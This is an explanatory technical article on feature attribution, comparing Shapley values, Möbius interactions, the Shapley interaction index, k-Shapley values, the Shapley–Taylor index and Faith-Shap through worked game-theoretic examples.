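# Shapley interaction indices as an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and complexity in explaining model predictions

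## Background: Shapley values and Möbius interactions as the two extremes

A machine-learning model takes in many features of a case, such as a borrower's income, age and debts, and returns a number, such as the probability of default. Feature attribution explains one such prediction by giving the features numbers that add up to it. The most prominent choice is Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to measure what each player in a cooperative game can expect to gain. They give each feature exactly one number, which keeps the explanation short but leaves out how features work in combination.

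A complex model's predictions can depend on combinations of features. In *shapiq*, a paper on the software package of the same name, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) give the example of latitude and longitude. Each conveys something alone, but an exact location requires both. An explanation could give the pair its own number, as well as triples and larger groups. Giving every group a number produces the Möbius interactions, which reproduce the model's output for every subset of the features. Shapley interaction indices cover the range between one number per feature and one number per group. A setting called the explanation order determines the largest group that may receive a number.

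### From a prediction to a game

Shapley values and Möbius interactions both come from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Here the players are the model's features, which form a set N of size n. A coalition is a subset T of N whose features count as present while the rest are absent. The game ν assigns each coalition a number, usually the model's output when it has only the features in T. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so analysts replace an absent feature with a baseline value or average the output over values it might have taken, and different choices give different games. The prediction is ν(N), and ν(∅) is the output with no features. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that subtracting ν(∅) from every value of the game leaves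 the Shapley values unchanged, so the examples below set ν(∅) = 0.

### Shapley values

When feature i joins a coalition T, the output changes by the feature's marginal contribution:

Δᵢ(T) = ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T)

The amount a feature adds to the output depends on which features are already present. Suppose a game has two features, and the output is 0 with neither, 4 with feature 1 alone, 2 with feature 2 alone, and 12 with both. Feature 1 adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. Crediting each feature with what it adds when it comes last gives 10 + 8 = 18, which exceeds the prediction of 12. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a more extreme example in which a game is worth 1 when all players are present and 0 otherwise. Every player adds the full 1 when it comes last, so the players cannot all be credited with their full contributions,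 and some system of weights is needed.

Shapley's answer was to average over all the orders in which the players could arrive. In a later paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a:

φ(i) = Σ Δᵢ(T) / [n · C(n−1, |T|)], summed over all coalitions T that do not contain i

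In a random order, feature i is equally likely to arrive in any of the n positions, which gives the factor n in the denominator. Once its position is fixed, every set of predecessors of the right size is equally likely, which gives the second factor. With two features there are only two orders, so feature 1 gets the average of 4 and 10, which is 7, and feature 2 gets the average of 2 and 8, which is 5. The two values sum to 12.

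Why this average and not some other? Because it is the only attribution rule that meets four requirements, or axioms, at once:

- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, as with an ensemble that averages several models, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that could trade places without changing the output get the same value.
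- Efficiency: the values sum to ν(N) − ν(∅), the prediction minus the output with no features.

Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives Shapley's original three axioms, one of which combines efficiency and dummy. It requires that if a set T of features determines the output by itself, so that features outside T never make a difference, the values inside T must sum to ν(T). Choosing T = N gives efficiency. If feature i never matters, N without i also determines the output, so the other features' values already sum to the total and i's value must be zero.

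### Möbius interactions

The Möbius interaction of a group S, written m(S), is the part of the output that appears only when all of S is present. Economists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi's 1959 work. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) defines it recursively as ν(S) minus the dividends of all smaller non-empty subgroups of S. In the two-feature game, m({1}) = 4 and m({2}) = 2, so m({1, 2}) = 12 − 4 − 2 = 6.

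The same quantity has a closed form:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · ν(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself and ∅

For three features this comes to

m({1,2,3}) = ν({1,2,3}) − ν({1,2}) − ν({1,3}) − ν({2,3}) + ν({1}) + ν({2}) + ν({3}) − ν(∅)

The alternating signs correct for double counting. Subtracting the three pairs removes each single feature's effect twice instead of once, so the formula adds it back once.

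A positive interaction means that the group adds more to the output than the sum of its parts' effects. A negative interaction usually indicates redundancy. If two features carry the same information, so that the output is 5 with either one and still 5 with both, their interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5.

What sets the Möbius interactions apart is that nothing gets lost. Adding up the interactions of all groups inside a coalition returns the game's value for that coalition:

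ν(T) = Σ m(S), summed over all subsets S of T

This follows from substituting the definition of m(S) into the right-hand side. For any L inside T, the value ν(L) then appears once for every group S that contains L and lies within T, with a sign that flips each time S grows by a feature. If T has r more features than L, those signs add up to (1 − 1)^r, which is zero unless r = 0, so only ν(T) remains. The Möbius interactions are also the only numbers with this property, so listing all 2ⁿ of them is another way of writing down the game.

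Game theorists often express the inversion formula using unanimity games. The unanimity game of a group S has the value 1 when all of S is present and 0 otherwise. Every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the Möbius interactions.

### How Shapley values divide the interactions

Since the Möbius interactions contain everything in the game, the Shapley values must be computable from them, and the formula turns out to be very simple:

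φ(i) = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features in its group. A feature gets all of its own effect, half of every pair interaction it belongs to, a third of every triple, and so on. In the two-feature game, feature 1 gets 4 + 6/2 = 7 and feature 2 gets 2 + 6/2 = 5, as before.

The equal shares follow from the random order of arrival. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition T as the sum of the Möbius interactions of all groups that consist of i and some (possibly empty) subset of T. These are the groups that i completes when it arrives after the features in T. In a random order, each of the |S| members of a group S is equally likely to arrive last and complete it, so on average each accounts for m(S)/|S|.

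The axioms give the same result without using orders. In the unanimity game of S, features outside S never affect the value, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal values by symmetry. Those values sum to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/|S|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity extends the result to all games. This argument also proves that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

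In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) trace the formula to a 1997 paper by the mathematician Michel Grabisch and list three works from 2020 to 2023 that independently rediscovered variants of it.

An interaction can also be divided unequally. Weighted Shapley values, which also go back to Shapley, use shares that the analyst fixes in advance, so they can treat two interchangeable features differently. The proportional Shapley value, proposed by Béal and colleagues, divides each interaction in proportion to what its members achieve alone. In the two-feature game, the features are worth 4 and 2 on their own, so it would split the interaction of 6 into 4 and 2. The totals would be 8 and 4, compared with Shapley values of 7 and 5. This method satisfies efficiency but breaks linearity. The equal split follows from the axioms, since the model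 determines the size of the interaction but not which division is right.

Splitting an interaction among individual features also hides it. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives an example in which feature 1 has an effect x₁ of its own, feature 2 has none, and the two together add a further I. The Möbius interactions are x₁ for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and I for the pair, which match how the game was built. The Shapley values are x₁ + I/2 for feature 1 and I/2 for feature 2. A reader who sees only the I/2 cannot tell that feature 2 has no effect without feature 1.

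Shares with opposite signs can cancel, as Bordt and von Luxburg note. Suppose feature 1 has an interaction of +6 with feature 2 and −6 with feature 3, and the game contains nothing else. The Shapley value of feature 1 is 3 − 3 = 0, but adding feature 1 to a coalition that holds only feature 2 raises the output by 6. The dummy axiom guarantees a value of zero for a feature that never affects the output, but features that do affect it can also have a value of zero.

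*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives a less artificial example, using a language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. It computes the model's Möbius interactions for the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone, but together they had a strongly positive interaction. The full sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96. By the inversion formula, that drop of 1.94 is the sum of all the interactions that involve "never". The Möbius interactions show that the model has learned the double negative, whereas the Shapley values split the pair's effect between the two words' separate scores. This limit comes from giving each feature a single score, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) still gives the inability to show synergy or redundancy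 between features as the reason for going beyond individual Shapley values.

### The four-feature game

The loss is easiest to see in a game with only one interaction. In the four-feature game, the output is 12 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise. This game is 12 times the unanimity game of the full set.

Feature 1 changes the output only when the other three features are already present, and it then adds 12. The weight for that coalition is 1/[4 · C(3, 3)] = 1/4, so feature 1's Shapley value is 3. By symmetry, the other three features also get 3 each. The Möbius interaction is zero for every group of one, two or three features, because no coalition of three or fewer features produces any output, and it is 12 for the full set.

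Now compare a purely additive model, in which each feature adds 3 whatever else is present. Its Shapley values are also 3 each. Its Möbius interactions are 3 for each single feature and 0 for every larger group. The two games agree only when no features are present and when all of them are:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Output, four-feature game | Output, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
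| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two games and correct for both, but the games differ greatly for someone who wants to act on the explanation. Removing one feature from the full set lowers the output by 3 in the additive model and by the entire 12 in the four-feature game. Adding one feature to the empty set raises the output by 3 in the additive model and does not change it in the four-feature game.

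Other games also have these Shapley values. If features 1 and 2 have an interaction of 6, and features 3 and 4 have another interaction of 6, each feature again has a Shapley value of 3. With ν(∅) fixed at 0, a game on four features has 15 free values, one for each non-empty coalition, and the four Shapley values determine only four combinations of them. The game can therefore change in eleven independent directions without changing its Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude more generally that one cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or of complex interactions.

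Efficiency ensures that the values add up to the whole prediction, but it does not solve this problem. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency. In the four-feature game, it assigns each feature 12/8 = 1.5, for a total of 6, which is only half of the prediction. In the *shapiq* paper, Muschalik and colleagues write that the Shapley value is typically preferred in machine-learning applications because it satisfies efficiency.

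### The explanation order

One number per feature is too coarse for the four-feature game. A number for every group of features describes it perfectly, but the full list has 15 entries for four features and about a million for twenty, which is generally too many to read. The explanation order, k, adjusts the level of detail by setting the size of the largest group that can receive its own number. It ranges from 1 to n, the number of features. At every order, the numbers must sum to the prediction minus the output with no features. This requirement, called interaction efficiency, extends the efficiency axiom from single features to groups.

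The explanation consists of the Shapley values at k = 1, where only single features get numbers, and of the Möbius interactions at k = n, where every group of features gets one. Bordt and von Luxburg proved the k = n result for the indices they introduced, and the main alternatives to those indices have the same two endpoints.

Between the two extremes, indices differ in how they handle interactions among more than k features, which get no number of their own but are still part of the prediction. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) explains that an index redistributes these interactions among the smaller groups, and that each number it reports is still a weighted sum of Möbius interactions. At k = 1, the axioms allow only the equal split. At k = 2, an explanation of the four-feature game has ten numbers, four for the single features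 and six for the pairs, and they must sum to 12 even though no single feature or pair has any interaction of its own. Symmetry requires all four features to get the same number and all six pairs to get the same number, but how much of the 12 goes to the features and how much to the pairs depends on the index.

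## The Shapley interaction index and k-Shapley values

One way to divide the 12 between features and pairs starts from the Shapley interaction index (SII), which game theorists had decades before it was needed for machine-learning models. The SII extends the Shapley value's method from single features to groups by computing an effect in every possible coalition and averaging the results. It does not satisfy interaction efficiency, so k-Shapley values correct the numbers to sum to the prediction.

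### The discrete derivative

The effect that the SII averages is the discrete derivative. For two features i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, it is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = ν(T ∪ {i, j}) − ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T ∪ {j}) + ν(T)

This is what feature i adds to the output when j is present, minus what i adds when j is absent. Swapping i and j gives the same number. The coalition T is the set of other features present in both cases.

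For a group S of any size, the formula becomes

Δₛ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · ν(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S

When the context T is empty, the derivative of S is the Möbius interaction m(S). In any other context, it is the sum of the Möbius interactions of all groups that consist of S and some (possibly empty) subset of T. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) build the derivative one feature at a time, so that the derivative of a triple is the change in a pair's derivative when the third feature is added to the context.

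As with Möbius interactions, a positive derivative means synergy and a negative one means redundancy, but each derivative describes only one context. In the four-feature game, the derivative for features 1 and 2 is 12 when features 3 and 4 are both present, and 0 in the other three contexts.

Calling every negative interaction "redundancy" is imprecise, however, because two opposite kinds of logic can produce the same negative number (Oh, 2026, *How do features act in an individual prediction?*). Suppose there are two yes/no inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we average over an input when it is absent. An OR function with both inputs at 1 has the values 3/4, 1, 1 and 1 for no input, the first alone, the second alone, and both, so the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. Here the inputs are redundant, since either one is enough to make the output 1. An AND function whose first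 input is 1 and whose second is 0 has the values 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 0, which gives 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4, but here the second input cancels the effect of the first. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases. A labelling that also used the feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of the remaining features identified them with an accuracy of about 0.75.

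### Averaging over contexts

A pair has a derivative for every context, which means four of them with four features and 2ⁿ⁻² with n. The SII combines them into one number:

SII(S) = Σ Δₛ(T) / [(n − |S| + 1) · C(n − |S|, |T|)], summed over all coalitions T that share no feature with S

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain the weights with a random order of arrival. They merge the group S into one artificial player, leaving n − |S| + 1 players who arrive in random order. The SII is the expected derivative for S at the coalition already present when the merged player arrives. When S is a single feature, there is nothing to merge, and the SII is the Shapley value. Dhamdhere et al. trace the version for pairs to a 1972 paper by Guillermo Owen. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits Michel Grabisch with extending it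 to larger groups in 1997, and Grabisch and Marc Roubens with the first axioms in 1999.

The fused player also gives a quick route to the formula in Möbius interactions, which Muschalik and colleagues list in their paper on graph neural networks:

SII(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all groups T that contain S

The argument is the same as for Shapley values, except that S is treated as a single player. T then has |T| − |S| + 1 members, each equally likely to arrive last. In the four-feature game, only the full set has a nonzero interaction, which is 12, so each single feature gets 12/4 = 3, each pair 12/3 = 4, each triple 12/2 = 6, and the full set 12.

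Other weights would also give an average, so the choice needs a justification. Grabisch and Roubens proved that the SII is the only index that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry for groups, equals the Shapley value for single features, and obeys the recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the number for a group S is the number for S without feature j in a game where j is always present, minus the number for S without j in a game where j is always absent. For a pair, this is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the four-feature game, if feature 2 is always present, the other three features share the 12 and feature 1 gets 4. If feature 2 is always absent, the output is always 0 and feature 1 gets 0. The difference is 4, as before. Applying the axiom repeatedly reduces any group to single features, whose numbers are already fixed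 by the Shapley axioms, so only one index can satisfy all the conditions.

Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is less natural than Shapley's own axioms and does little except force uniqueness. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) derives the same index using an axiom about partnerships, which are groups whose members affect the output only when all of them are present. A partnership's interaction must equal the value it would get as a single player. In the four-feature game, features 1 and 2 are partners. Merged into one player, they share the 12 with features 3 and 4 and get 4, so their interaction is 4. This axiom seems easier to defend on its own merits than the recursive one, and it makes the SII look less like a technical convenience.

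The SII is easy to confuse with an average of the joint marginal contribution ν(T ∪ S) − ν(T), the total that the group S adds to the context T. In the *shapiq* paper, Muschalik and colleagues call such averages generalized values and reserve "interaction index" for averages of discrete derivatives. In the additive model where each feature adds 3, a pair adds 6 in every context, so its generalized value is 6 although the features do not interact. The discrete derivative is 0 because it subtracts what each feature adds by itself. Joint Shapley values, which Harris and colleagues proposed in 2022, do sum to the prediction, but they are generalized values, so a large one is not evidence of an interaction.

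### What the average can hide, and a second meaning of "order"

Derivatives from different contexts can cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with majority games, in which the output is 1 when at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three features, two are enough. The derivative for features 1 and 2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the empty context, because together they form a majority. When feature 3 is present, either of them completes the majority without the other, and the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The average is zero, as it is for every pair in larger majority games, even though the output of these games depends entirely on features acting in combination.

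They also call the three-feature game's SII of −2 for the triple non-intuitive, but this complaint is weaker. Each pair has a Möbius interaction of 1, so the three pairs add up to 3. The output is only 1, so the triple must contribute −2. Its SII equals its Möbius interaction, and any index that reproduces the whole game will give the triple this same value.

Tsai and colleagues give a more realistic example of cancellation. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. A team of two or more produces 1 unit per person, minus a loss p for every pair in the team, because two people may fail to cooperate. One would therefore expect a pairwise interaction near −p. With p = 0.1, the derivative for two people is 1.9 when nobody else is there, since they get the task started. It is −1.1 when one other person is there, and −0.1 with two or more others. The SII gives equal weight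 to each of the ten possible context sizes, from zero to nine others. It is exactly 0, because the two smallest contexts contribute 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, which cancels the −0.8 from the other eight.

One remedy is to report the context sizes separately. In *Technical Note* (2020), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues split a pair's SII into components for contexts of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 2 other features. The SII is the plain average of these components. In their example, a picture of a face, the two eyes should interact when much of the rest of the face is visible, and hardly at all without it. They call the size of the context the "order" of the interaction, and the components are known as multi-order interactions. This order is different from the explanation order k. A multi-order interaction of order 8 is a number for two features, measured while eight others are present, whereas an explanation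 of order 8 gives numbers to groups of up to eight features.

### Why the numbers do not sum to the prediction

The SII values for single features are the Shapley values, which already sum to the whole prediction. As Tsai and colleagues note, interaction efficiency could then hold only if the values for all larger groups summed to zero. In the four-feature game, the single features sum to 12, the pairs to 24, and the triples to 24, and the full set has a value of 12. The total is 72, six times the prediction. Some texts nevertheless list efficiency among the SII's properties. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, for instance, lists an efficiency axiom that covers only single features.

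Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds 1 for each of three features that is present and a further c when all three are. They expect a pairwise explanation to give each feature 1 and divide c equally among the three pairs. The SII instead gives each pair c/2, so the pairs sum to 1.5c. If a model's output is 1 when all n features are present and 0 otherwise, each pair gets 1/(n − 1), so the n(n − 1)/2 pairs together get n/2. The inflation grows with the number of interacting features, so no single scaling factor can remove it from a model that contains interactions of different sizes. In majority games, the sum of the SII over all groups alternates in sign and grows without limit as features are added, while the output being explained stays at 1.

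### The correction: k-Shapley values

A fix for pairs already existed before this criticism. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced interaction values for SHAP, a widely used method that explains predictions with Shapley values. These values form a square table with a row and a column for each feature. The SII of a pair is split equally between its two cells. Each diagonal cell holds a feature's main effect, defined as its Shapley value minus the sum of the other cells in its row. Each row therefore sums to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table sums to the prediction minus the output with no features.

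One of their examples is a decision tree for the risk of a disease. The risk is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and about 0 for everyone else. The tree's four branches have equal numbers of patients, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, knowing one symptom raises the expected risk to 40 and knowing both raises it to 80. Each symptom has a Shapley value of 30, and the pair has an SII of 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. The table splits this SII equally between the two off-diagonal cells, so each contains 10, which is only half of the interaction. Each diagonal cell contains 30 − 10 = 20, and the four cells sum to the increase of 60 over the average.

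*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) derives the value these numbers give for any coalition. It is the sum of the members' Shapley values, minus half the SII of each pair with one member inside the coalition and one outside. The full set has no such pairs, so nothing is subtracted and its total is correct.

Bordt and von Luxburg extended the repair to every order. Their k-Shapley values, Φₖ, are also known as k-SII. They start from the Shapley values at k = 1 and add one group size at a time:

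- A group of size k gets its SII.
- A smaller group S keeps its number from order k − 1, plus B₍ₖ₋|S|₎ times the sum of the SII over all groups of size k that contain S.

The factors B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, B₄ = −1/30. They appear because the total must stay the same at each step. Adding a pair's SII to the explanation also adds B₁ times that amount to each of its two features, so 1 + 2B₁ must be zero and B₁ is −1/2. Adding a triple's SII also adds B₁ times that amount to each of its three pairs and B₂ times that amount to each of its three single features, so 1 + 3B₁ + 3B₂ must be zero and B₂ is 1/6. Each new group size fixes one more number in the same way. According to the *shapiq* paper by Muschalik and colleagues, k-Shapley values are the only values that satisfy interaction efficiency and agree with the SII for groups of size k.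 The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap restore efficiency by giving up this agreement.

### The four-feature game at every order

In the four-feature game, the SII is 3 for each single feature, 4 for each pair, 6 for each triple and 12 for the full set. At k = 1, the explanation consists of the four single-feature values, each equal to 3.

At k = 2, each pair gets a value of 4. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so its value changes from 3 to 3 − (4 + 4 + 4)/2 = −3.

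At k = 3, each triple gets 6. Each pair belongs to two triples, so its value changes from 4 to 4 − (6 + 6)/2 = −2. Each single feature belongs to three triples, so its value changes from −3 to −3 + (6 + 6 + 6)/6 = 0.

At k = 4, the full set has a value of 12. The value of each triple becomes 6 − 12/2 = 0 and that of each pair becomes −2 + 12/6 = 0. The single features stay at 0 because B₃ is zero.

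| Order k | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | – | – | 12 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | – | – | −12 + 24 = 12 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 6 | – | 0 − 12 + 24 = 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The values have the correct sum at every order, but most of the individual values at k = 2 and k = 3 correspond to nothing in the game. Adding a feature never lowers the output, yet every feature has a value of −3 at k = 2. The pairs have no effect of their own, but their values are 4 at k = 2 and −2 at k = 3. Intermediate orders can therefore include effects that the model does not contain, and the sign of such an effect may flip when k increases by one. Raising the order changes the existing values as well as adding new ones.

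The same thing happens in the model with the extra c for three features. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3, and subtracting half of each of its two pair interactions leaves a main effect of 1 − c/6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, but only 1 − c/6 makes the values sum to the output of 3 + c.) With c = 12, the main effect is −1, even though each feature adds 1 on its own. Their objection about wrong signs therefore also applies to the corrected index. The correction fixes the total by lowering the main effects, and leaves the inflated pair interactions unchanged.

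The k-Shapley values for the largest groups have a clear meaning. In the four-feature game, the value of 4 for features 1 and 2 is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from absent to present. Someone who wants to know only that can read the values for pairs and ignore the rest. The values for smaller groups are partly adjustments that make the total add up, so it is a mistake to read them as effects.

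### Where the larger interactions go

How much of each number is a balancing item follows from a formula that expresses k-Shapley values in Möbius interactions:

Φₖ(S) = m(S) + Σ c(T) · m(T), summed over all groups T that contain S and have more than k features

c(T) = Σ C(b, j) · Bⱼ / (b − j + 1), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k − |S|, with b = |T| − |S|

For a group S of up to k features, Φₖ(S) includes the full Möbius interaction of S, plus a share c(T) of the interaction of each group T that contains S and has more than k features. The share can be derived by writing Φₖ(S) as the sum of Bⱼ · SII(S ∪ L) over all sets L of j features outside S, for every j from 0 to k − |S|, and then replacing each SII with its Möbius form. For a given T, there are C(b, j) ways to choose L from the b features of T outside S.

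The theorem in Bordt and von Luxburg's paper has C(k − |S|, j) where it should have C(b, j), so implementing it as printed can give wrong values. In the four-feature game, b is 3 for a single feature at k = 2, and the share is 1/4 + 3 · (−1/2)/3 = −1/4. Multiplying by 12 gives −3, as in the table. The printed formula gives 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, or +1 for each feature, and the explanation would sum to 4 + 24 = 28. At k = 3, the corrected formula gives shares of 0 for single features, −1/6 for pairs and 1/2 for triples, which also match the table.

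At k = 2 the shares are simple. An interaction among t features, with t at least 3, gives each of its pairs 1/(t − 1) of its size and each of its single features 1/t − 1/2:

| Size of the interaction | Share of each feature | Share of each pair | All features | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 | −2/5 | 1/9 | −4 | 5 |

A single feature's share of an interaction among three or more features is always negative, so a positive interaction lowers its members' main effects and raises the effects of its pairs. The two totals move further apart as the interaction includes more features. An interaction among 10 features adds a total of five times its value to the pairs and subtracts a total of four times its value from the single features.

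A reader cannot tell from the order-2 explanation alone whether this has happened. Consider a second game in which each of four features lowers the output by 3 and each pair adds 4, with no larger interactions. It has the same order-2 explanation as the four-feature game, −3 for each feature and 4 for each pair, and the same full output of 12. But one feature alone gives an output of −3, two give −2 and three give 3, where the four-feature game gives 0 each time. The explanations differ at k = 3. The second game still has −3 for each feature and 4 for each pair, with 0 for each triple, while the four-feature game now has 0 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 6 for each triple.

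## Two other definitions: the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap

At k = 2, the k-Shapley values give each feature −3 in the four-feature game, although no feature ever lowers the output. Other indices divide the same total of 12 differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley–Taylor index (STII) in 2020, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed Faith-Shap (FSII) in 2022. Both satisfy interaction efficiency at every order, as the k-Shapley values do, so the choice among the three depends on which other properties an index should have.

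### What the four axioms leave open

All of Shapley's axioms extend from single features to groups. Linearity is unchanged. Under symmetry, replacing a feature in a group with an interchangeable one does not change the group's number. Under the dummy axiom, a group gets zero if it contains a feature that never changes the output. Interaction efficiency replaces efficiency. At k = 1, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, but Tsai and colleagues stress that many indices do for larger k.

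In the four-feature game, interaction efficiency allows more than one solution at k = 2. If each feature gets a and each pair gets b, efficiency requires 4a + 6b = 12. The k-Shapley values satisfy this with a = −3 and b = 4, but a = 0 and b = 2 also works. So does a = 3 and b = 0, which gives each feature its Shapley value and each pair zero. In general, an interaction among more than k features leaves one unknown for each group size from 1 to k, and efficiency supplies a single equation, so it determines the values only when k = 1.

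The axioms do fix each feature's total share of the prediction. If we split each pair's number equally between its two features and add the halves to the features' own numbers, we get the Shapley values. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* proves this for the order-2 versions of all three indices. In the four-feature game each feature belongs to three pairs, so the k-Shapley values give −3 + 3 · 4/2 = 3, and the solution with a = 0 gives 0 + 3 · 2/2 = 3. The indices differ in how they divide this total between the feature's own effect and its pairs.

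### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues close the gap with the interaction distribution axiom. It applies to games with a single interaction, where the output is c if every member of a group T is present and 0 otherwise. In these games, every group smaller than k and strictly inside T must get zero. This prevents large interactions from affecting the values of small groups.

Together with the other four axioms, this determines the whole index. Take an interaction of size 1 among the t features in T. Groups with a member outside T get zero by the dummy axiom. If t is less than k, the new axiom removes every smaller group too, so T itself gets the full 1. If t is at least k, only the groups of exactly k features inside T are left. There are C(t, k) of them, they are interchangeable, and they must sum to 1, so each gets 1/C(t, k). Linearity extends the result to all games:

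STII(S) = m(S), if S has fewer than k features

STII(S) = Σ m(T) / C(|T|, k), summed over all groups T that contain S, if S has exactly k features

In the four-feature game at k = 2, single features get 0 and each pair gets 12/6 = 2. At k = 3, single features and pairs get 0 and each triple gets 12/4 = 3.

The original definition uses a random order of arrival. For a group S of size k, the discrete derivative of S is taken at the set of features that arrive before every member of S, and the index is the average over all orders. Unlike the SII, the index does not merge S into one player first, so the context ends as soon as any member of S arrives and tends to be smaller. In the four-feature game, the pair of features 1 and 2 has a nonzero derivative only when features 3 and 4 have both arrived first. This happens in one order out of six, which gives 12/6 = 2, whereas merging the pair makes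 it one out of three and gives 4. The closed form for groups of size k is

STII(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δₛ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), summed over all coalitions T that share no feature with S

The "Taylor" in the index's name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its derivatives at one point. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability x, and let g(x) be the expected output. The features in a group of size s are all present with probability xˢ, so g(x) is the sum of m(S) · x^|S| over all groups S, including the empty one. Then g(0) is the output with no features and g(1) is the prediction. If we expand g around x = 0, the term of order j at x = 1 is the sum of the Möbius interactions of all groups of size j. If we stop the series after order k − 1, the Shapley–Taylor numbers for groups of size k add up to the remainder. In the four-feature game, g(x) = 12x⁴ has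 no terms below the fourth order, so at k = 2 and k = 3 the remainder is the entire 12.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* gives a newer interpretation of the pair numbers. It starts with feature 1 alone, adds the other features in random order, and after each addition computes feature 1's Shapley value in the game restricted to the features present. The average change in this value when feature 2 is added measures feature 2's influence on feature 1's attribution. The Shapley–Taylor number for a pair is the sum of this influence in both directions. In the four-feature game, feature 1's Shapley value is 0 until the other three features have all been added, when it becomes 3. Feature 2 is the last of the three in a third of all orders, so its influence is 1, and the two directions add up to 2.

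Unlike the values for smaller groups, those for the largest groups mix interactions of different sizes. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that these values combine interactions of size k with all larger ones, and that increasing k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. Each group's value changes only once as k increases. For example, when k rises from 2 to 3, the values for pairs become their Möbius interactions, and they stay the same at every higher order.

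### Faith-Shap: the best fit over all coalitions

Faith-Shap starts from another property of the Shapley value. Suppose we assign each feature a number and want the numbers in each coalition to add up to something close to the game's value for that coalition. With 2ⁿ coalitions and only n numbers, an exact match is usually impossible, so we minimise a weighted sum of squared errors. With suitable weights, the solution is the Shapley values, a result that Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

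In the two-feature game from the first section, the features produce 4 and 2 alone and 12 together. We want one number for each feature, as close as possible to 4 and 2, with the two numbers summing to 12. Since 4 and 2 sum to 6, we need to add another 6 in total. Adding 3 to each minimizes the total squared error and gives the Shapley values, 7 and 5.

Tsai and colleagues extend the fit to groups. Faith-Shap consists of the numbers Φ(S), for all groups of up to k features, that minimise

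Σ μ(T) · [ν(T) − Σ Φ(S)]²

The outer sum runs over all coalitions T, and the inner sum over all groups S inside T with at most k features. The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. Every other coalition has the weight μ(T) = 1/C(n − 2, |T| − 1), up to a constant factor that does not affect the solution. With 11 features, a coalition of one or ten has a weight of 1, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/126. There are 462 coalitions of five and 11 of one, so the total weight of the coalitions of five is a third of the total weight of the coalitions of one.

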